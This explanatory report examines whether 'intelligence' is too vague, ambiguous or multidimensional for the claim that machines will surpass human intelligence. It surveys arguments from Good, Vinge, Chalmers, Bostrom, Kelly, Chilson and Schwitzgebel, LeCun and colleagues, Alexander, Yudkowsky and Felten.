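# Whether "intelligence" is too vague a word for the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence

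## The claim that machines will surpass us, and the ways a word can be imprecise

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence when people do it. Since at least the 1960s, some writers have expected machines to surpass humans. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) opens *The Singularity* by asking, "What happens when machines become more intelligent than humans?" This report uses "the surpassing claim" for the statement behind that question, that machines will become or have become more intelligent than humans. Critics object that "intelligence" has no single agreed meaning, and that the claim is therefore imprecise or even empty.

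The objection starts with the wording of the question. "More intelligent than" requires some quality that both sides have in some amount. "Humans" might mean an average adult, the cleverest person alive or everyone together. "When" presupposes an event that somebody could recognise and date. Chalmers concedes that his argument for an explosion of ever greater intelligence depends on intelligence existing and being comparable between systems, and that someone might deny that any single property deserves the name. He sets this doubt aside at first and assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value.

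The paper uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A measure that only ranks intelligence is enough to apply the term "AI+". Applying "AI++" also requires measuring distances, because it involves comparing the gap between the machine and the most intelligent human with the gap between that human and a mouse, and a ranking doesn't show the size of either gap.

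### What the standard definitions leave open

Chalmers took the basic argument from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

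Read literally, this definition is very demanding. The machine must beat the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at novels, both by a wide margin. The definition fails even on trivial cases such as noughts and crosses, where nothing can far surpass a careful child because good play by both sides always ends in a draw. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, a wiki page for AI safety researchers, deals with this by requiring a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either clearly better than all humans or optimal, so that nothing could do better. Good does not settle how far "far" is or which activities count as intellectual. Comforting a grieving friend takes thought, for example, but whether it counts is arguable. Elsewhere Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination, which already treats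 the intellect as having separate parts, with machines better at some and people better at others.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected "greater than human intelligence" within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not define the phrase. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human mind. Only the first is plainly a case of machines surpassing people, because in the others people are part of whatever does the surpassing. Vinge remarked that even in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that team counts as a superhuman intelligence, the event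 had already happened by 1993. If it does not, the criterion must be something other than test marks, and Vinge does not specify what.

Vinge separates two grades of superhumanity. A mind like ours that merely runs faster has "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than that, though Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog's life.

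In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) tentatively defined a superintelligence as any mind whose cognitive performance is far above that of "humans in virtually all domains of interest". One chapter later, it has to outdo "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The second version sets a higher standard by comparing the machine with the best minds rather than with humans in general, but a lower one by requiring it to excel in "many" domains rather than "virtually all". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) points out that Bostrom concedes that the definition is vague, and that it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

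Bostrom then divides the idea into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares these forms to the ways a baker can be better, which include baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. The division helps, but the definition of quality superintelligence relies on the word "smarter", so the hardest part of "intelligence" remains undefined. Neil Lawrence (2016), in *machine learning futures 6*, noticed that Bostrom had not defined intelligence and defined it as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. Intelligence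 would then depend on the energy saved on one task at a time rather than on breadth across domains.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

"Imprecise" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which of them is the trouble.

A vague word has borderline cases and no sharp cut-off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "tall", since there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings, such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Vague and ambiguous words differ in how close together their possible meanings are. "Tall" could be made precise as "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", which are nearly the same, whereas there is no range of meanings between the two senses of "bat".

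Other words are multidimensional, meaning they cover several qualities that can vary separately. The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden give "healthy" as an example. Suzy may have the better heart and Bill the better joints, and whether Suzy is healthier overall depends in some way on how they compare in each respect. How a word applies can also depend on the speaker's standard. A sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old will disagree about who is "old" without either being wrong about anyone's age.

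A speaker can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, and vagueness by setting a cutoff, even an arbitrary one. With a multidimensional word, they have to choose how much each quality counts towards the total. If the standard varies, they have to say which one they are using.

"Intelligent" has all four faults. Its ambiguity shows up among the writers who popularized the claim that machines will surpass us. Suppose a machine thinks exactly as an ordinary person does, but a million times as fast. Vinge, Bostrom and Chalmers could agree on every fact about this machine and still classify it differently. Vinge would call it weakly superhuman, and Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence, so in his usage the machine is no more intelligent than the person.

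The standard for machine intelligence has changed over time. Bostrom recounts that in the late 1950s, several experts thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Chess programs later beat the world champion, and opinion changed because it turned out that an algorithm could play superb chess and do nothing else. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". People were partly moving the goalposts, but they had also learned that good chess does not require general intelligence.

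Multidimensionality is the kind of imprecision that most weakens the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence, because it affects comparisons too. "Tall" is vague, but "taller than" hardly is, since a man of 181 cm is taller than a man of 180 cm wherever one draws the line for "tall". Switching from "intelligent" to "more intelligent than" doesn't remove most of the imprecision in the same way, because intelligence has several dimensions and the comparison depends on how we weight them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "intelligent" as a word of this type, which leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them.

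### Heaps, and why borderline cases leave clear ones alone

Vagueness has the longest history of the four, and it is the fault that most readily leads people to conclude that a word is empty. An ancient model for this conclusion is the sorites paradox, named from the Greek for "heap" and traditionally credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain cannot make the difference, so two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, nor, after enough steps, do a million. The same argument in reverse starts with a heap of a million grains, removes one at a time, and concludes that a single grain is a heap.

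The same steps apply to a series of programs, each of which solves one more problem than the last, from none to all of a million. The program that solves none is not intelligent, and solving one more problem never makes an unintelligent program intelligent. So the program that solves all million is not intelligent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), most philosophers who work on vagueness think that an argument of this form must contain a mistake, but they disagree about where it lies. Epistemicists believe that "heap" has a sharp boundary which nobody can discover, so one of the "if" steps is false. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true when it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. "One million grains make a heap" is therefore true, while a sentence about a medium-sized pile may be neither true nor false.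 Both views preserve the clear cases. A more drastic response is to accept the paradox and declare vague words incoherent or applicable to nothing. That would rule out "bald", "old" and "blue" as well as "intelligent", so a critic who wants to single out intelligence needs a different argument.

We can doubt whether a vague word applies in borderline cases and still be confident in clear ones. Suppose people's cut-offs for "tall" follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, as in an illustration in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The chance that a randomly chosen cut-off lies below a man's height is then 50 percent if he is 180 cm tall, about 98 percent at 190 cm and about 2 percent at 170 cm. Forecasts about machines have had clear cases too. Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody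 did, and we can tell that without a sharp definition of "ultraintelligent".

We can also be unsure whether a word applies because we lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness separates absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from the far more common ones that are doubtful only relative to some means of settling them. Whether a certain program reasons better than a certain lawyer may be unclear because nobody has run a good test. Running one would help, but not if two people have all the results and still weigh them differently.

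### Which humans?

Suppose that three people and a machine each draft contracts and diagnose illnesses, and that a fair examiner marks the work out of 100.

| | Contracts | Diagnoses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Ben | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Cara | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The median mark among the people is 60 on each task, so the machine surpasses the typical person at both. Its average is also higher than anyone's. But Ana is better than the machine at contracts, and Ben is better at diagnoses. If they open an office and divide the work, the office scores 90 on both tasks and outscores the machine on each. The machine's lead on average also depends on weighting the tasks equally. If contracts count for nine-tenths of the total, Ana scores 83 and the machine 80. The machine has what theorists call dominance only over Cara, because it is at least as good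 as her on every ability compared and better on at least one.

The literature uses all of these yardsticks. Bostrom reports surveys that asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, but some researchers interviewed separately found the idea of a "human level" ill-defined or misleading. Chalmers's AI+ has to beat the most intelligent person on one overall measure, while Good's machine has to beat every specialist at the specialist's own work. Bostrom's book also attributes collective intelligence to firms, research communities and humankind as a whole, and it sets a "civilization baseline" at the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. A machine could pass the typical person decades before it passed that baseline, or pass one and never the other.

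The comparison also depends on which aids the humans may use. Bostrom's ordinary human baseline is an adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries around 2014. Without a fixed date, the comparison would undermine itself, because an adult today can use AI, and a person who knows when to copy the machine's answer will do at least as well as the machine.

These questions now apply to real machines. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems carry out long tasks on their own or in large teams, and they often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so they surpass the typical person in that field under any weighting, and it now matters in practice whether we compare them with the best expert, an organisation or all of humanity.

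People have responded to the vagueness of "intelligence" in five ways. Some hold that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, so the claim that machines will surpass us has little or no content. Others think the word is fuzzy but good enough, as "tall" is for describing a stranger. Some theorists want a formal definition that would give any system, human or machine, a score. Others would replace the word with a particular capacity or effect, such as the ability to design better machines. A fifth proposal is to describe how people's perception and experience of the world will change once machines mediate them.

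## The case that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" because intelligence has more than one dimension. He was attacking a familiar kind of graph that runs from a small animal at one end to a genius at the other. Such graphs treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that machines only have to increase.

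Kelly compares the graph to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below mammals and mammals below people. That ladder is a myth, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, and a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. If intelligence had a single dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but nobody has a measure that would do it. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects machines to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. He thinks AI will produce kinds of thinking that no animal has, just as engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He expects people to call these kinds of thinking "smarter" because they solve problems we can't, but he considers them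 only different.

Kelly's argument shows that some comparisons of intelligence have no answer, such as squirrel against octopus, but not that all of them lack one. A machine that matched people at every kind of thinking and beat them at one would be smarter than humans however anyone weighted the kinds of thinking. Kelly replies that no such machine will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a device that does everything does each thing worse than a specialised device would. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly may be right, but he is making a prediction about engineering, and it makes sense only if we understand what a machine smarter than humans would be. He also allows that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

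Philosophers raised similar doubts before and after Kelly's essay. Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument for an intelligence explosion and complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++ without measuring intelligence. Chalmers had replied that he needed only some quantity "G", which Pigliucci thought was left entirely unspecified. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional and intelligent agents as "well-ordered in the mathematical sense". In a well-ordered set, any two members have a definite ranking and every group has a lowest member. The claim that machines will surpass human intelligence requires only a clear comparison between the machine and humans, even if the squirrel and the octopus can't be ranked.

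### Whose score?

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make the argument more carefully. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the "linear model", which ranks all intelligent beings at least roughly on one scale. The model places narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above them. Forecasts of exponential growth also rely on the model, because plotting intelligence over time requires a scale for intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human level on the scale is "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled".

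The standard for "smarter than humans" shifts because people revise it once machines meet it, as they did with chess. By "vague", Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly mean that the standard is multidimensional. They imagine someone trying to make it precise by listing every type of cognitive task, giving each a weight, measuring how well a system does at each and combining the results into one number. The formula might even lower the score of any system that is very bad at something important. Suppose this formula, "Model X", gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such total assumes that success in different environments is commensurable, meaning that it can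 be measured on a common scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't build the two models, so the size of the disagreement is a conjecture. It would be small if abilities mostly rose together, which is an empirical question. They also concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so some comparisons give the same result under different models. The choice of weights determines which side ranks higher only when each is better at something that matters, as with Ana, Ben and the machine.

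One objection to "smarter than humans" is that there is no principled reason for humans to set the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. People learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, hold little in working memory and soon forget what they have learned. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Faulting a language model for doing badly in a desert without a power source would be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for poor echolocation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and their competence fits the narrow range of tasks they adapted to, so "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a general ability.

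The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this worry with Chalmers in *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). As Chalmers summarises it, any measure of intelligence that humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure still captures something people care about, so it matters enormously if machines far exceed us on it. He added that if there is a less human-centred measure, his argument may work with that too.

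The reply about what people care about is the better of the two. Someone who fears for their job, or for human control of the future, needs to know how well machines do the things people do, and other species' standards are irrelevant to that. But the reply narrows the claim from intelligence in general to performance on a list of tasks that humans chose. Some researchers accept this openly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks "On what types of intelligence? And compared to which humans?" and stipulates that "AGI" means roughly median human ability and "ASI" means superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. Chalmers's other reply is harder to assess without a measure of intelligence. In a public conversation with Dennett, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve a very wide range of goals. That definition doesn't mention humans,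 but somebody still has to choose the range of goals.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more fundamental doubt, which is whether a single capacity underlies good performance everywhere. If one did, we could measure it and stop arguing about how to weight different abilities. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that they are part of one ability. Leaving vision out would omit a large part of human cognition, and including it means deciding how much it counts. IQ tests don't settle this for machines. Language models already score above the human average on them, but even if such scores track some broader ability in people, they may not do so in a system built differently.

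### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence with a distinction between "familiar" and "strange" intelligence, which depends on resemblance to us, not on the amount of intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it produces that behavior by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity.

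A strange intelligence will combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program mislabels it. Critics took such errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing about the objects. Later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested instead that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. Humans have comparable blind spots, since optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

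Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics can't disprove high overall ability by citing a bizarre failure on one task, and enthusiasts can't prove it by citing an excellent score on one test, such as an IQ test.

How much a failure matters still depends on which version of the surpassing claim is meant. If a program mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, that is weak evidence about its average ability but good evidence that it doesn't have dominance over people, since they do better at this task. Bostrom's definition allows a few such lapses because it requires superiority only in "virtually all domains". Good's requires superiority in all intellectual activities, so a single failure may refute the claim that a program has surpassed people in his sense.

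### Humans as specialists

Other critics object to the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as moving about and understanding what we see. We find those things easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round. By this account, even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is bad at chess, because an ordinary computer program can beat him. We call him good only because we compare him with other people. The paper's verdict is just as relative, since it compares him only with machines. The example also relies on a narrower version of the surpassing claim, that machines are better than humans at chess,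 which everyone understands and accepts.

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three conditions for a definition of AGI. It must describe something achievable, it must really be general if it claims to be, and there must be a way to measure progress towards it. They find that the popular definitions fail:

- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent, because human cognition isn't general.
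- Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues call this infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in all of them.
- OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues say that nobody could assess this, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

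Their table of failures lists OpenAI's wording a second time, credited to different researchers, and faults it for inconsistency instead, though they do say that a definition can fail in several ways. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions by whether they require a breadth of tasks, the capacity to learn new ones, a list of capabilities or a single underlying mechanism, and judges each kind incomplete by itself.

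The charge of inconsistency depends on the word "general". Without it, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still describes a machine that matches an educated adult, and one could test for that. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that a misleading name can lead a field towards the wrong goal. That is a fair point about what researchers should aim for, but the claim that machines will surpass us is a forecast, and someone can make it without recommending any goal.

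Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement, meaning intelligence that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond us. They propose to measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Adaptation speed is easier to test than an endless checklist, but if one system learns languages faster and another learns to handle tools faster, someone must still decide which counts for more. They also leave "useful" undefined, and their definition still uses the phrase "exceed humans", now applied task by task.

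### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Part of their case rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. As stated in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the theorem holds that no algorithm outperforms any other when we average uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type. People often cite it to show that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

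For example, suppose there are three lamps in a row, each on or off, and a program must predict the third from the first two. There are eight possible rows. One program always predicts that the third lamp will match the second, one always predicts that it won't, and one always predicts "on". Whatever the first two lamps show, the third is on in one possible row and off in another, so each program is right in four of the eight rows. If one program does better than another on some rows, it does worse on equally many others.

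This result depends on counting all eight rows equally. If one switch controls all three lamps, only two rows ever occur, and the program that predicts a match is always right. Real problems are more like this case. Lattimore and Hutter show that if simpler problems count for more, some learners do better on average than others. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the data. No real computer could fully run the learners with the best guarantees, but the principle doesn't depend on them. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the world contains and how well a learner's assumptions fit them.

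If the theorem applied to real minds, it would prove far too much. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that it would make general learning futile, contrary to all experience. It would also make a physicist no smarter than someone who guesses by tossing a coin, since the two would tie across all possible problems. Anyone who uses it to deny that machines could be smarter than people must also give up the claim that people are smarter than worms.

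The theorem rules out a system that beats every other at every possible problem. It still allows a machine that beats every person at everything people have ever tried to do, provided that the machine does worse on patternless problems that never come up.

Goldfeder and colleagues add a separate argument from the theorem, based on resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should outperform it. They doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry could match the best protein-folding system, unless it contained specialised parts of its own. Even if they are right, machines could still surpass human intelligence, because that claim compares machines with people. A general system could come second to a dedicated protein program and still do better than every biologist.

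### General or universal?

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, put the specialist argument more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean a design that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and today's large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he thinks it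 matters more that people evolved to hunt and gather and then invented chess and the 747 than that they play chess imperfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered that people are neither universal nor general. They doubt that the brain approximates a Turing machine, and argue that even if it does, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive what we are missing.

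Hassabis's distinction is sound, but it does little to support the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence. A cheap laptop could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, so in his sense it is as general as a brain or a frontier AI model. To call one system more intelligent than another, we have to compare what each achieves with limited time and memory, and on that point Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument. But their "tiny sliver" is less impressive than it sounds because, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, the comparison is with every possible problem, and hardly any of those would ever matter to anyone.

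### Rejecting the wording and keeping the forecast

Several of these critics expect much of what the surpassing claim predicts. Columbia Engineering reports that LeCun said "I hate that term" of AGI in a talk about how AI will match and exceed human-level intelligence. He prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", as he said in a speech transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He objects to the word "general" but is content to talk of machines exceeding us. Kelly expects AIs to exceed our thinking in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any single AI to do so in all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues make superhuman performance the goal of the field.

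People who disagree about words don't necessarily disagree about the future, either. A month after their dispute, LeCun and Hassabis each said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it. Later in 2026 they were further apart. The Decoder, in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, reported that LeCun didn't consider current language models intelligent because, in his view, intelligence shows only in solving new problems without prior training. By that definition, no amount of knowledge or trained skill would make a machine more intelligent than humans.

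Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt part of the forecast. They think people will probably keep some strengths as long as human minds and machines work differently, so they consider an AI that is better than us at some things and worse at others much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything. Dennett told Chalmers in 2019 that conscious AI was possible in principle but that we would never see it, much as nobody will build a bridge across the Atlantic.

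The psychologist Steven Pinker takes this argument furthest, though he says explicitly that the word isn't meaningless. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognise Superman if they met him. We do have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they rely on separate technologies rather than a single power, and Pinker expects the same to be true of intelligence.

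Aaronson answered that if we could recognise a superintelligence, the concept is coherent and the only remaining question is whether anyone can build one. He suggested that a nineteenth-century sceptic might have scoffed at the idea of a single device that plays music, keeps a calendar and does difficult calculations. The computer shows that one machine can combine abilities with nothing obvious in common, but not that every combination people imagine will arrive. Pinker gave the counterexample of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that forecasters promised in the 1960s.

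## The case that an ordinary, fuzzy word is enough

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks "intelligence" needs no more precision than everyday words already have. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he answers the charge that arguments for an intelligence explosion depend on Platonism about intelligence, the belief in a pure essence that clever beings have more of. Alexander replies that the arguments need only ordinary concepts, which he describes as "bundles of useful correlations".

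His example is strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many smaller claims, such as that Tyson would beat her at wrestling, lift heavier weights and grip harder. Each of these breaks down further, since grip can be tested in several ways and on many days. The sentence is true even though strength has no essence. Nobody needs to check every smaller claim, which would be impossible, because they will probably all turn out to be true or all turn out to be false.

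The shorthand stops working if we compare Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger. Tyson might win the fight and Schwarzenegger might lift more, and the word "stronger" is not precise enough for either of them to be objectively stronger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, because he was better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

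Alexander also says that people could fairly abandon the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights. His defence of "intelligence" therefore depends on whether mental abilities tend to go together. He reports that, in people, the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, is 0.72, while the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) By that comparison, "intelligent" is about as useful a word as "strong". But the two halves of one written exam cover only a narrow range of mental abilities, and grip strength is a similarly narrow measure of the body.

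Alexander extends the argument to machines. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, did better than its predecessors on both halves of the SAT, and he expected bigger models with more training data to keep improving at many things together. He thought the result would be smarter than humans in many ways but perhaps not all, since humans don't outdo chimpanzees at everything either. His version of the claim that machines will surpass us requires only that they lead in enough respects for the gap between humans and chimpanzees to seem a fair comparison.

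To show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can take the steroids and become stronger. We can follow this story without a theory of strength. He acknowledges that the story doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Where the bundle can come apart

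People's abilities may go together partly because people share a design. Nearly everyone can see, remember last week, speak a language and pick up a cup. AI systems vary much more, and engineers can leave any of these abilities out. The people who know the rules of tennis best have often played it. A program that handles only text might get full marks in a written exam on those rules, but it couldn't hold a racket. We may therefore learn little about a machine's other abilities from its score on one, and it may be pointless to ask whether a text program is smarter than a self-driving car.

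Much of the recent progress in AI has come from more data and computing power, which tend to improve many abilities in the same model, so those abilities rise together fairly consistently from a model to its successor. But the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence compares machines with people, and abilities that rise together within each group needn't do so across both. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, but it can't box. Most of us would still call it stronger, because lifting is what we want from a crane. We let one ability stand for all the others, and someone who calls a machine "smarter than us" may be doing the same without noticing.

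Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the fuzzy word "intelligence" with a story about chess, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town player, gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. A woman named Tessa tells him that such odds would require a rating of about 2330, which he doesn't have. Humman objects that no single number could sum up his play, because every player is stronger in some areas and weaker in others. He loses, but still believes that nobody in the "top tier", where he places himself, is better than anyone else there.

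The rating is an Elo score, a number calculated from past results and used to estimate one player's chance of beating another. Tessa explains that Elo scores don't require a single mechanism in a player's head whose strength they measure. In each possible position, one of two players would probably find the better move, by a small or large margin. If the same player has the advantage in nine-tenths of positions, that player will usually win, and one number predicts this well despite the exceptions. Chess results could have gone in circles, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but they mostly don't, which is why the ratings work.

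Tessa also asks Humman whether he is smarter than a squirrel. If intelligence couldn't be compared because it has many dimensions, he couldn't be smarter. Humman answers that language and abstract thought put people in the top tier and that nothing can be higher. Anyone who rejects the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence on Humman's grounds has to draw a line between the comparisons they accept and the ones they don't, and Humman has no reason to draw his just above himself. Kelly can avoid part of this problem by doubting that anyone can rank animals by intelligence, but few people would go that far.

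Chess makes the argument easier, though, because its rules determine who wins and therefore how much each skill counts. Being good in positions that often arise counts for more than being good in positions nobody reaches. Intelligence in general has no such rules. Yudkowsky's International Master seems to recognise the difference. He tells Humman that one player can be "just better than another" in the smaller universe of chess, but he is also certain that Humman knows a great many things he doesn't.

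### Machines larger than people

Ben Garfinkel and colleagues satirized this kind of objection in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017). They report that prominent computer scientists, philosophers and physicists have come to believe that machines may one day be as large as humans, or even larger. They offer seven arguments against this view, the second of which is headed "The Meaninglessness of 'Human-Level Largeness'".

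The objection to "smarter than humans" works just as well against "larger than a human". Size has several dimensions, including height, weight and volume, and there is no agreed formula for combining them. A ladder, for example, may be taller than a person but weigh less. We can still say that an oil tanker is larger than a human, so a comparison across several dimensions can be meaningful without an agreed formula.

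But intelligence is harder to measure than size. People broadly agree on what to measure for size, and they can do it with weighing scales and tape measures. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, note that length, mass and volume all have ratio scales, which have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as heavy as another. Nobody has a comparable scale for wit or good judgement, and people disagree about whether wit is part of intelligence.

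Geometry also links the different measures of size. If we double every edge of a steel cube, its volume and weight both increase eightfold. No such law connects skill at algebra with skill at calming a frightened child.

The satire is funny because we have seen tankers, which exceed us in height, weight and volume. Kelly in effect expects intelligent machines to be more like ladders, which are taller than us but lighter. The satire shows that his argument about meaning fails, but not which kind of machine engineers will build.

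### Better at everything, or better on balance

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), on a Princeton University blog. He argued that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's "heresies" were true, because it only has to outperform us. He also argued that a comparison is possible when an ability has several dimensions, using the example of a center fielder in baseball, who must run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and hard. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, and is therefore a better center fielder than he is, no matter how much throwing counts compared with hitting.

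Felten concludes that if machine intelligence remains multidimensional, machines will overtake us in one dimension after another rather than on a single day. The first commenter on the post asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know the skills of playing center field, and whether we can measure them as objectively. Felten's argument needs a list of skills, which baseball already has but somebody has to write for intelligence.

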